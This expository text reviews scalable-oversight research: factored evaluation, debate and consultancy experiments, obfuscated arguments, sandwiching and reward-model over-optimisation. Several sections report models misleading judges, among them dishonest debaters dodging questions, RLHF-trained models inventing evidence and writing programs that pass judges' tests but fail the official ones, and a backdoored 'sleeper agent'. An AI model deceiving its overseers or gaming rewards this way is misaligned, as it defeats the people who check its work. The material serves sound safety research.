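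Ought also tested a simpler version in which quotations supported the main claim directly, without subclaims. Its accuracy was 0.65 with the best settings, and the difference from the 0.69 achieved with subclaims may have been due to chance. This is a serious gap in the evidence, because factored evaluation is supposed to let weak judges handle harder claims by adding levels. The comparison even slightly favoured the longer arguments, since some of their judges could read up to 600 characters, while judges of the simpler version could read 400.

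### Why judges got claims wrong

To study the mistakes, Ought used the middle setting in the table above, under which it counted 9 false claims accepted and 12 true ones rejected. (An accuracy of 0.59 corresponds to 8 false claims accepted, so one of the published figures must be slightly off.)

For 8 of the 9 false claims, judges did not notice that key evidence was missing. One argument, in simplified form, was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited about its spread. None established that the reviewer was excited because of the political statement, and in fact the reviewer cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could object only with quotations, and no quotation showed that this evidence was missing.

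Short quotations could also mislead. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The supporting quotations described the characters as "rich kids" and "brats", and someone who read only those might think the characters were probably in high school. The rest of the review made clear that they were immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but this evidence was scattered and hard to fit within the second expert's 200-character limit.

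True claims failed for a similar reason. In 6 of the 12 cases, the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. For example, a critic may convey admiration for a film by describing its scenes over a whole paragraph, without praising it in any one sentence. Mistakes by the experts who built the arguments, such as choosing a claim whose truth was debatable, contributed to 8 of the 12 failures.

The judges also disagreed widely about the same steps, and they tended to believe what they read, even when the claim was false. This explains why the results depended so much on the settings. If only one judge out of seven notices a flaw, using the lowest estimate will reveal it, while using the median will not. But using the lowest estimate also means that a single confused judge can cause a true claim to be rejected.

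Ought expected larger arguments to help, along with rebuttals in the experts' own words, but it had tested neither. Its employees created the claims and arguments, with instructions to choose claims that suited short arguments. The results therefore provide little evidence about claims that require longer chains of reasoning.

### Experts who were honest on request

Ought did not reward the honest expert in the 2019 game for winning. The experts in the film experiment also followed instructions, and their pay did not depend on the verdict. The trials therefore tested the judges' discernment more than the effect of incentives on the experts.

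The acceptance rates give a rough idea of how well such verdicts would work as incentives. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that a right answer costs an expert €20 more in effort than a plausible wrong one, and that the client pays only for accepted answers. With Ought's best settings, judges accepted 42% of true claims and 4% of false ones, so a fee of about €53 would make honesty worthwhile. With the median and a threshold of 75%, they accepted 25% and 16%, so the fee would have to be about €222.

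These figures are probably too optimistic. An expert paid for every accepted claim would learn what judges overlook. The expert could, for instance, choose false claims whose only flaw is a missing piece of evidence, and judges would then accept more than 4% of them. To measure this, an experiment would have to pay honest and dishonest experts according to the verdict over many rounds and see whether the honest ones keep winning.

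Ought turned instead to tools for forecasting, and then to Elicit, an AI research assistant that initially helped people review scientific literature. In 2019, machines couldn't yet replace the participants. Ought reported that a version of the language model GPT-2 split up numerical questions the way people did only 15% of the time. Stuhlmüller later explained that choosing a task for the early experiments had been about as hard as choosing the procedure. When a trial failed, Ought often couldn't tell whether the procedure was at fault or whether a simpler task would have tested it better. He thought a product with real users would make it clearer which tasks to study.

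Elicit also took a different approach to supervision. Stuhlmüller wanted to build complex reasoning out of smaller models whose steps people could understand, rather than train one large system solely on people's judgments of its final answers. He expected to still need some of that training, but thought reducing it would help.

### Physics debates at OpenAI

While Ought was studying factored evaluation, a team at OpenAI tested debate with people. In *Writeup* (2020), Barnes, Christiano and colleagues stated what Ought's documents had only implied, that if a method failed with human experts, it would also have difficulty with superhuman AI.

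The team took its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require understanding more than calculation. One puzzle is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble melts. The level stays the same, because the cube displaces its own weight in water and melts into that weight of water. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. This is a harder test than a hidden review, because judges can know every fact in the puzzle and still not see which answer follows from them.

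At first the debaters wrote freely, and the debates didn't work reliably even with very smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could avoid difficult questions. For example, when an honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the ice had frozen unevenly, the opponent pretended not to understand and replied with a different question.

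The team therefore introduced rounds. Each debater made a few claims and objected to the other's, the next round dealt with one disputed objection, and the judge mainly decided the last and narrowest dispute. This made evasion harder but gave more importance to ambiguous words. In a debate about an iceberg with air inside, one debater argued:

1. When the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water.
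2. Water therefore spills over the edge.

If "the iceberg" means only the ice, the first claim is true, but the second doesn't follow, because the ice fills space below the waterline that the air took up before. If it means the ice and the air together, more displacement would raise the water, but the displacement doesn't increase. The debater could choose whichever meaning suited the claim under attack. An honest opponent had too few characters to explain this to the judge reliably.

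To prevent this trick, Barnes and colleagues let debaters cross-examine an earlier copy of their opponent. The copy would have no information about which part of the argument had since been attacked, so it couldn't adjust its definition to fit. With an AI system, this only requires saving a copy. For people, the team proposed giving each debater a partner who would leave the room and later answer questions, having read only the early part of the debate. The honest debater could then quote the answer and attack whichever claim it made false. The method looked promising in several examples, but the team was still easily finding failures in its rules.

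### Flaws that neither side can find

Beth Barnes, one of the researchers, found another kind of failure when she played both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water further. She reasoned that without friction both had to squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and would therefore squirt further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't identify the mistake.

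In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater makes a long argument with very few flaws. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step is wrong, so the honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere.

Their example from formal logic shows how to construct such an argument for any false claim F. Alice picks an unrelated statement A that, as far as either debater can tell, is as likely to be true as false. She then claims:

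1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Together, these would prove F. Since F is false, exactly one of them is false. If A is true, the second is false. If A is false, the first is false, while the second counts as true in formal logic because its condition isn't met. Bob knows that one claim is false but has to guess which to attack. Alice then defends that claim in the same way, with another statement that neither can settle. After ten rounds, her full argument would contain 1,024 small claims, of which one is false. Bob has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching it by guessing. Otherwise, the judge examines a true claim and decides for Alice.

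If the judge instead ruled against any long argument whenever the opponent insisted that it contained a mistake, a dishonest opponent could defeat a correct argument of 1,024 steps by falsely claiming that one of them must be wrong. Whether or not the argument is correct, the judge sees a long argument, an opponent who can't locate an error, and a last step that looks fine. The judge could settle the matter by checking all 1,024 steps, but then the debate would be unnecessary.

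Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct such dishonest arguments for every physics question they had been studying. A judge could not identify these arguments by length alone, because some honest arguments already contained about 30 claims when the debaters had written out less than half of them. To favour the honest side in these long arguments, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a small claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect. However, they had not systematically shown the dishonest arguments to other experts, so a better physicist might have spotted the flaws.

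Experts can run into the problem because they often know things in a different way from how they would have to prove them. A physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may sense which approach is sound, but can't pass that experience on to a layperson. The physicist has to argue in simple, explicit steps, and this argument may be much longer and take an unfamiliar route. An AI system that learned its concepts from huge amounts of data could be in the same position. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) makes a related point about computation. An argument that is short for an AI system may become far too long even for the system to write out once every step has to be simple enough for a person. If the length were cubed, for example, 1,000 steps would become a billion.

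The debate theorem of 2018 avoided this problem by assuming debaters with unlimited computing power, who would always find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano concluded that, with realistic debaters, a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for random checks to find a mistake, or robust enough to survive a few mistakes. They believed that many important decisions can't be supported by such arguments. They also thought that theory and experiments with AI systems had become better ways to study the problem than more trials with people.

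### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a partial solution in which the honest side no longer has to find the false step. One debater, the prover, divides a claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, states how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim whose estimate seems wrong, and the debate continues there.

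Suppose Alice, the prover, claims that a large number is prime. It is the product of two large primes. Nobody has found them, but Bob can tell with a fast test that the number isn't prime. Alice divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into 100 ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. Under the older rules, Bob has to choose one range to dispute, and he picks the right one 1% of the time. As the estimator, he can instead say that each range is 99% likely to contain no factor. By these estimates, the 100 ranges contain one factor on average, which is consistent with his view that the number isn't prime.

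Alice now has to show that one of Bob's estimates is wrong. His estimate of 99% is only one percentage point too low for 99 of the ranges and much too high for the other one, but Alice doesn't know which one that is either. If she picks a range and divides it into another 100 parts, Bob's estimate for any part that contains no factor is off by at most a hundredth of a percentage point. Alice can't win because she doesn't know where the flaw is, although not knowing this protected her before.

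The procedure must also protect honest provers, and for this it relies on its main assumption, stability. Suppose Alice has a correct argument with 100 steps, all of which must be true. Bob could again give each step a probability of 99%. If he treats the steps as independent, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being right (0.99¹⁰⁰), yet he is wrong by just one percentage point on each step, which is hard for Alice to prove. An argument is stable if its conclusion doesn't change much when the estimates shift slightly. For example, if any 60 of the 100 steps were enough to establish the conclusion, Bob could deny it only by being badly wrong about many steps, and Alice could expose one of those errors.

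With stable arguments, an honest debater needs only about as much computing power as the opponent. But nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments, and the long physics arguments that troubled Barnes and Christiano often failed if a single step was wrong. The guarantee against dishonest provers is also less practical than it sounds, because the proof shows that a reasonably small program could make good enough estimates, but not that training would find it. Someone also has to judge the smallest claims correctly, and Ought's judges often got them wrong when given a few lines from a film review.

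## Tests of judges who know less, 2021 to 2026

Ought and OpenAI used people as experts because no machine could yet argue about a film review or a physics puzzle. By 2021, language models had been trained on more text about medicine or history than any one person could read, and researchers began to use them as the experts.

### A model between two groups of people

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching, in which a model is better at a task than one group of people and worse than another. The weaker group tries to get reliable work out of the model without help from the stronger group, who grade the result at the end. Bowman and colleagues use her example of medical advice. A language model has been trained on a great deal of medical research, some of it outdated, and on many uninformed social media posts. People without medical training try to get it to give only sound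 advice, without asking a doctor or consulting the medical literature. Doctors then review the advice. If it is poor, the researchers change the method and start again. They hope to find a method that works on the first attempt, because no expert will be able to grade a system that surpasses all experts.

Bowman and colleagues ran a first, simplified trial in 2022 with a chat assistant from Anthropic. They used multiple-choice questions with known answers in place of expert graders. One set, MMLU, comes from school, university and professional exams, and participants found it hard mainly because they lacked the facts. The other, QuALITY, asks about stories of around 5,000 words. Reading a story takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had five minutes per question, while the assistant had the full text. QuALITY therefore tests, on a small scale, the case in which a system handles more material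 than its judge can read.

| Correct answers | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant alone, simplest method | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Assistant alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the assistant, votes pooled | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the assistant did better than either did alone. On the exam questions, they covered 55% of the distance between unaided people and experts:

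(75.4 − 57.2) / (90.0 − 57.2) ≈ 0.55.

Researchers call this share the performance gap recovered, and it was 63% on the stories. Participants found their own ways to check the assistant. On the stories, they asked it for a quotation and looked for the passage. On the exam questions, some restarted the conversation and asked about each option separately to see whether its replies were consistent.

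Supervising a superhuman system would be harder in several ways. Participants saw the right answer after each question, so they could learn which tactics worked. Bowman and colleagues also excluded one of the five participants on each task for doing too well without help. Working alone, the excluded participants scored 84% on the exam questions and 89% on the stories, better than the other four did with the assistant, even when those four pooled their votes. The groups were also sometimes confidently wrong. When a pooled vote was 99% confident, the highest level allowed, it was right on only 81% of exam questions and 88% of story questions.

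### When the model overtakes the experts

Sandwiching works only while some people are better than the model. The history of GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein and colleagues released in 2023, shows how quickly that can change. Specialists wrote the questions so that a web search would not answer them. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), highly skilled people from outside the field got 34% right, compared with 25% for guessing, although they could use the web freely and took over half an hour per question on average. Experts who had a doctorate in the field, or were working towards one, got 65%, or 74% after discounting flaws they identified later.

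Half an hour of web access therefore closed less than a quarter of the gap between guessing and expert accuracy. Many of these questions also require several steps of scientific reasoning, which search results don't supply.

Developers often report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert reviewers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39% on it when the test came out. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 96% for GPT-6 Astra. The experts' 65% is not directly comparable, because it covers the full set, while Diamond includes only questions that both reviewers got right. Still, a new expert would be unlikely to reach 96%, so a scientist who supervises such a model on questions like these probably now knows less than the model does.

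A model that scores 96% disagrees with the answer key on about eight questions. Experts also wrote the key, so some of these disagreements may be errors in the key. For questions without a key, no one who knows more than the model is left to act as the expert in a sandwiching test.

### Two debaters or one consultant

Most tests of debate have compared it with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. Researchers usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed with the consultant would score 50%. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes this setup as a worst case of RLHF, where a system defends wrong answers as readily as right ones.

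One study used people as judges, and both people and GPT-4 as experts. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used stronger language models as debaters. In both studies, judges answered questions about stories they couldn't read. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added questions on which judges had all the information but were less capable than the experts. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tried a form of debate in which the second expert may agree with the first.

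| Study | Task | Judge | What the judge lacks | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human experts | Story questions | People | The story | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 as expert | Story questions | People | The story | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | Story questions | People | The story | 88% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | Story questions | Language models | The story | 76% | 54% |
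| Kenton and colleagues | Nine sets of questions | Language models | An article on three sets, ability on most others | Higher than consultancy on all nine | Lower |
| Elasky and colleagues | Programs and logic puzzles | Language models | Ability | 7 to 16 points higher for three pairs of models, no gain for two | Baseline |

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team. Two debaters read a science fiction story and argued for opposite answers to a question about it. The judge saw only their arguments and short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Both debaters had a reason to win, whereas Ought had only asked its honest experts to be honest. Each debater's score depended on the probability the judge finally gave their answer, and the researchers ranked debaters by average score. Debaters couldn't choose which side to take, so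 the experiment tested whether the honest debater would win, not whether an expert would choose to be honest.

The accuracy figures also indicate how strong an expert's incentive to be honest would be. When right and wrong answers are equally common,

share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted = 2 × accuracy − 1.

The difference is 0.68 for debates between people and 0.48 for human consultants. In the earlier example, where a wrong answer saved the expert €20 of effort, the client would have to pay €29 per accepted answer with debate and €42 with consultancy. With the language-model judges that Khan and colleagues used, the fees would be €38 with debate and €250 with consultancy.

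Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 was much worse at deception. Judges chose correctly in 87% of cases when it defended the wrong answer, but only 74% when it defended the right one, perhaps because it lied so clumsily that judges noticed. This partly explains why debate had no advantage with GPT-4, and it offers little reassurance about models that lie better.

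Khan and colleagues tested how judges' accuracy changes as models get more persuasive. They had a model write up to 16 versions of an argument and used another model to pick the one most likely to convince a judge. Judges became less accurate as consultants improved, because the models gained more when defending wrong answers. In debates, the models gained more when defending right answers, so judges became more accurate. This is encouraging for debate, but developers had already trained these models to be honest, and a deceptive model might behave differently.

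Accuracy also doesn't measure how confident judges are. Michael and colleagues gave each judge log₂(p) points, where p is the probability that the judge put on the right answer, and deducted 0.05 for every extra round. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates between people but −1.24 with human consultants. Judges with consultants picked the right answer 74% of the time, yet they would have scored better by answering 50% at the start and stopping, which gets −1. The deduction for extra rounds accounts for at most about 0.2 points of the difference. The rest came from confident mistakes, since a judge who puts only 5% on the right answer gets −4.3.

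A developer could use only the verdicts that judges are sure of. When Khan and colleagues discarded debate verdicts in which the judge was less than 75% confident, they kept 65% of the questions and accuracy rose to 94%. The remaining questions are probably the easier ones, so a system trained only on them would get no guidance on the discarded ones.

### Finding the evidence or judging it

The judge can't read the story, since a judge who could would hardly need a debate. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge couldn't tell. When software verifies the quotations, debaters can withhold evidence but can't falsify it, as in Milgrom and Roberts's model, so competition between them tends to bring the evidence out.

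Michael and colleagues ran debates between people in which the debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. Much of the debaters' help may have been finding the right passages, which the judge could then understand with ordinary reading skills. That kind of help is useful to a client who has read none of the thousand reports an expert has read, but not to a chess player who sees the whole board and still can't understand a move.

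Kenton and colleagues tested both situations. On three sets of questions, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. Debate helped every judge except the weakest, but all of them did better with the article than with a debate about it. On five other sets, covering subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, judges and debaters had the same information, and the judges were mostly weaker models. Judges still did better with debate than with consultancy, but hardly better than when they answered alone. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 were the two judges moderately weaker than the debaters. GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate, while Gemini Pro 1.0's gain may have been due to chance. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did better without a debate.

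Consultancy is a weak standard of comparison because the consultant misleads the judge half the time, so a method that beats it may still be no better than having no adviser. Debate did beat having no adviser on questions about stories the judges could not read, raising human judges' accuracy from 60% to 88%. The 2024 results were much less convincing when judges were less capable than the debaters. Kenton and colleagues suspected that their judges, which had been trained mostly to answer questions, might do better after some training in judging debates.

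They also looked at cases in which the expert defended the answer it would have chosen, as a trained system normally would. On the five sets without an article, the expert chose correctly 84% of the time. But when it acted as a single consultant, judges were about as likely to believe its wrong answers as its right ones. Rewards based on such verdicts would reinforce whatever answers the system already gave. When the expert faced an opponent, judges rejected somewhat more of its right answers but also many more of its wrong ones.

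### A critic who is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues also studied tasks on which judges can see everything. A stronger model, the proposer, writes a program or solves a logic puzzle and argues that its answer is correct. A critic then says whether it agrees, and why. A weaker model, the judge, reads all this and decides whether the answer is correct. In the consultancy condition, the judge hears only the proposer. Neither the proposer nor the critic has to defend an answer it thinks is wrong, so forced lying doesn't put consultancy at a disadvantage.

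The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid of coloured squares into another. Test cases or a hidden solution established the truth. Elasky and colleagues measured the judges by macro-F1, the average of two scores, one for recognising correct answers and one for recognising incorrect ones. Each score is

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

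Macro-F1 penalises judges who accept every answer. If 70 out of 100 answers are correct and a judge accepts them all, the judge's accuracy is 70%, but the F1 scores are 0.82 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, which average to a macro-F1 of 0.41.

| Expert model | Judge | Task | Expert solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 points |
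| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 73.7% | 65.2% | 7.3 or 14.0 points, depending on the judge's instructions |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones and the judge checked what the critic said. The critic was no better than the judge at this in the last two pairs. The judge's own ability to solve the problems doesn't explain which judges gained from debate. Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight and gained a lot, whereas Qwen3-4B solved half its problems and gained nothing.

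For example, a critic might object that a program fails on an empty list. The judge can check this by working through the program with an empty list, or it can just report that one expert found a fault and the other disagreed, and then pick a side. In the three pairs where debate helped, reviews of correct verdicts found that the judge had done its own checking in 78% to 100% of cases. Without a critic, gpt-oss-20B checked in 67% to 82% of cases, but with one, it checked in only 16% to 31%. Qwen3-4B also checked less when a critic was present, so a second opinion seems to have discouraged both judges from checking for themselves.

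Where debate helped, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected about as many right answers as before. This matters for training because rewarding a wrong answer makes it more frequent, whereas failing to reward a right one only slows learning. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. When the experts then replied to each other, 94% to 99% of verdicts in these three pairs stayed the same, so a single criticism may be enough, and it uses fewer resources.

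These results are the best evidence so far that debate can help with a gap in reasoning, but they come from only five pairs of models. The same two pairs failed both conditions, so nobody can tell from these data whether either condition alone would be enough. The successful pairs were also the most capable ones. Elasky and colleagues present the conditions as a hypothesis and recommend that, before using debate, developers check whether the critic beats the judge. This check requires ground truth, which open-ended tasks lack. A developer would have to test the critic on programs and assume that it also beats the judge on, say, research proposals.

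In the successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 came within 3 points of the critic's. The judge mostly adopted the critic's assessment, which works well if the critic is sincere. The critics in this experiment gained nothing by misleading the judge, but an expert trained to win might learn to mislead, for instance with obfuscated arguments like those that caused problems in OpenAI's physics debates.

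### Wider gaps and more persuasive experts

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied what happens as the gap between overseer and expert grows. They had language models of different strengths compete in four games, including debate, the party game Mafia and a game about backdoors hidden in code. The games test a mixture of reasoning, deception and knowledge. They rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess, separately for each side of a game. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, debate gave the overseer the highest success rate at a given gap, but in every game the overseer succeeded less often as the supervised model got stronger.

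A developer could try to avoid a large gap by proceeding in stages. A trusted model would oversee a slightly stronger one, which would then oversee the next. Engels and colleagues calculated how many stages give the best chance that all of them succeed. An example with invented numbers illustrates why more is not always better. On the Elo scale, a player who is rated d points below an opponent wins with probability

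1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

Suppose the strongest model is 800 points above the first overseer, and the rules of the game give every overseer a 400-point advantage.

| Stages | Chance that one stage succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Using smaller stages makes each one safer but gives the plan more chances to fail. In this example, even the best plan fails two times out of three. Stages help only if the rules favour the overseer enough, which again depends on the method of oversight.

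AI systems have also become more persuasive. In 2023, student debaters could stand in for future AI systems because they argued and lied much better than GPT-4. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters. This makes it riskier to rely on a single adviser, since judges in the consultancy experiments did worse as consultants became more persuasive. In a debate, both sides have the same skill, so judges do better with more persuasive debaters only if the added skill helps the honest side more. It did in the experiments where the story was hidden from judges, but Kenton and colleagues found no clear trend on questions where judges had all the information.

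### Oversight of software in 2026

Language models are cheaper judges than people and have replaced them in much of this research. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, included some human participants in a version of sandwiching. A person who isn't a software developer starts with a vague request for a website, such as a platform for sharing recipes. The system divides the project into small decisions and asks the user to choose between options or rank them. The user can also answer "don't know" or "don't care". A model then uses these answers to write the detailed requirements that a professional would give to programmers.

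Zhou and colleagues measured what share of the user's actual wishes ended up in the document. Compared with an ordinary conversation, their method raised this share from 50% to 67% with GPT-5, from 57% to 62% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 36% to 55% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They highlight the Gemini result, a relative improvement of 54%. But Gemini reached 46% without asking the user anything, which is better than it did with an ordinary conversation, so its baseline was unusually weak.

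In most of these tests, a language model with a list of wishes played the user, so they give little evidence of how well people cope. The method addresses Wentworth's worry that clients don't know what to ask for, but it does not show that users can recognise when an expert is misleading them, because the system had no reason to.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reported in October 2026 that there was no documented use of scalable oversight in production at leading AI companies, although a company could use it without disclosing it. The paper also argues that the amount of AI output may overwhelm human supervisors long before its content exceeds what experts can understand. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. The paper's analysis of leading open-source AI projects found that code output had grown while human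 reviewers wrote fewer comments per line.

The debate experiments barely address this problem, because each judge considered one answer at a time. The closest test is still the one from 2022, in which people had five minutes for a 5,000-word story.

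## What training for approval does to answers, 2022 to 2026

Most experiments on debate and consultancy measured how often judges were right but did not train a system on their verdicts. Training can make the same judges less reliable because it changes the answers they see. A weakness in their judgment that rarely mattered before training may affect half of all verdicts afterwards.

### Gold scores and proxy scores

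Measuring over-optimisation with people is expensive because it takes many new judgements at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a large reward model from the InstructGPT project, with 6 billion adjustable parameters, and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels, then trained a language model to get high scores from one of the smaller models. Because the gold model could score any answer without new human judgements, they could track both the smaller model's scores and the gold scores throughout training.

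The smaller model's score kept rising. The gold score rose, reached a peak and then fell.

To describe the curve, Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence, a measure of how far a system has moved from its starting point. For example, a system that now always gives an answer it used to give once in 1,000 times has a KL divergence of ln 1,000, or about 6.9. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning follows

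R(d) = d(a − b ln d),

where the starting model scores 0. The number a reflects how much training helps at first, and b how quickly the reward model becomes misleading. With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.4, the law gives:

| KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 64 | 8 | 1.3 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.0 |
| 225 | 15 | −1.2 |

The peak comes at ln d = a/b − 1, which is 1.5 here. At a KL divergence of 148, the system is no better than before training, and beyond that it is worse. A developer who looked only at the reward model's score would see steady progress throughout.

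Larger reward models had a smaller b, while a hardly changed. Lowering b from 0.4 to 0.3 would move the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to 106 and raise the best score from 1.8 to 3.1. Training reward models on more comparisons also helped, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model had much the same effect as stopping early. It did not raise the gold score a system reached at a given distance from that model, but Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on their settings.

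Gao and colleagues attributed the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may learn to favour length, and training then produces answers so long that extra length no longer improves them. Random errors in the reward model can't explain the fall. If they vary as much as true quality does and both follow a normal distribution, half of every gain in the reward model's score is a real gain in quality, so the gold score rises more slowly but never drops.

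The researchers also tested a simpler method, in which a system writes n answers and the reward model picks one. They fitted a slightly different formula, d(a − bd), to results with n up to 1,000. It correctly predicted the results with n up to 60,000, which is better evidence for the formula than fitting it afterwards would have been. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reported that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train no separate reward model. That study used GPT-4's judgments as a stand-in for the truth.

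### How far more judgements help

Gao and colleagues found no clear formula for the effect of additional data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the best attainable gain grows roughly with

√min(ln M, K).

They proved upper and lower bounds of this form in a simplified model, then tested the form with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The form fitted well, including when they added random errors to the labels.

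Extra comparisons improve a system slowly because the attainable gain depends on the logarithm of their number, M. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles ln M but raises the attainable gain by only about 41%. By the same formula, developers should let a system move further from its starting point only as fast as ln M grows. Moving further than the data supports risks over-optimisation.

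A developer can also collect new comparisons of the system's current answers during training and retrain the reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing training into k such rounds adds b × d × ln k to the final gold score. In the table above, using two rounds instead of one would raise the score at a KL divergence of 148 from 0 to about 3.4.

All these results concern how well a reward model copies its judge. The gold model is right by definition, so the experiments can't show what happens when the judge is wrong. Gao and colleagues called this their main limitation and gave the example of people choosing an option that only appears to match what they want. New rounds of comparisons don't correct such systematic errors.

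### When wrong answers became more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested people's verdicts on a model's answers before and after RLHF. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story from QuALITY and argued for its choice. Judges had three minutes, with the story in front of them, to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and judges had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it and write their own tests. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers for the stories and 10 students with programming experience for the programs, and paid them more for correct verdicts.

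Wen and colleagues used automatic rewards in training instead of verdicts from these judges. For the stories, they tried two reward models, one trained on earlier judgements about the same kind of question and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest official tests, because judges in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. This reward matched judges' verdicts almost as well as the judges matched one another.

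| | Stories, specific reward model | Stories, general reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in answers that judges approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Judges' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that judges accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, and with the general reward model it fell by 1.8 points. With the specific reward model, judges did worse than chance after the model was trained. On the programs, they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests than before, so they hadn't become lazier.

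The trained models supported wrong answers with plausible invented evidence, such as economic statistics, while the untrained ones often contradicted themselves. Trained models also wrote programs that were harder to read. In one case, the program written after training passed only 26.8% of the official tests, down from 58.3% before training, but it passed every test a judge wrote. The earlier program had failed the judge's first test.

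As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models on the ground truth. Those models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled judges far less often. The training method itself could therefore improve answers.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong answers with a probe, a small classifier that uses a network's internal activity. An earlier probe had detected flawed programs from a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them when a trigger appeared in the prompt. That probe scored 99.3% on a scale where 50% is chance. A similar probe did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' models, even after they tried to improve it.

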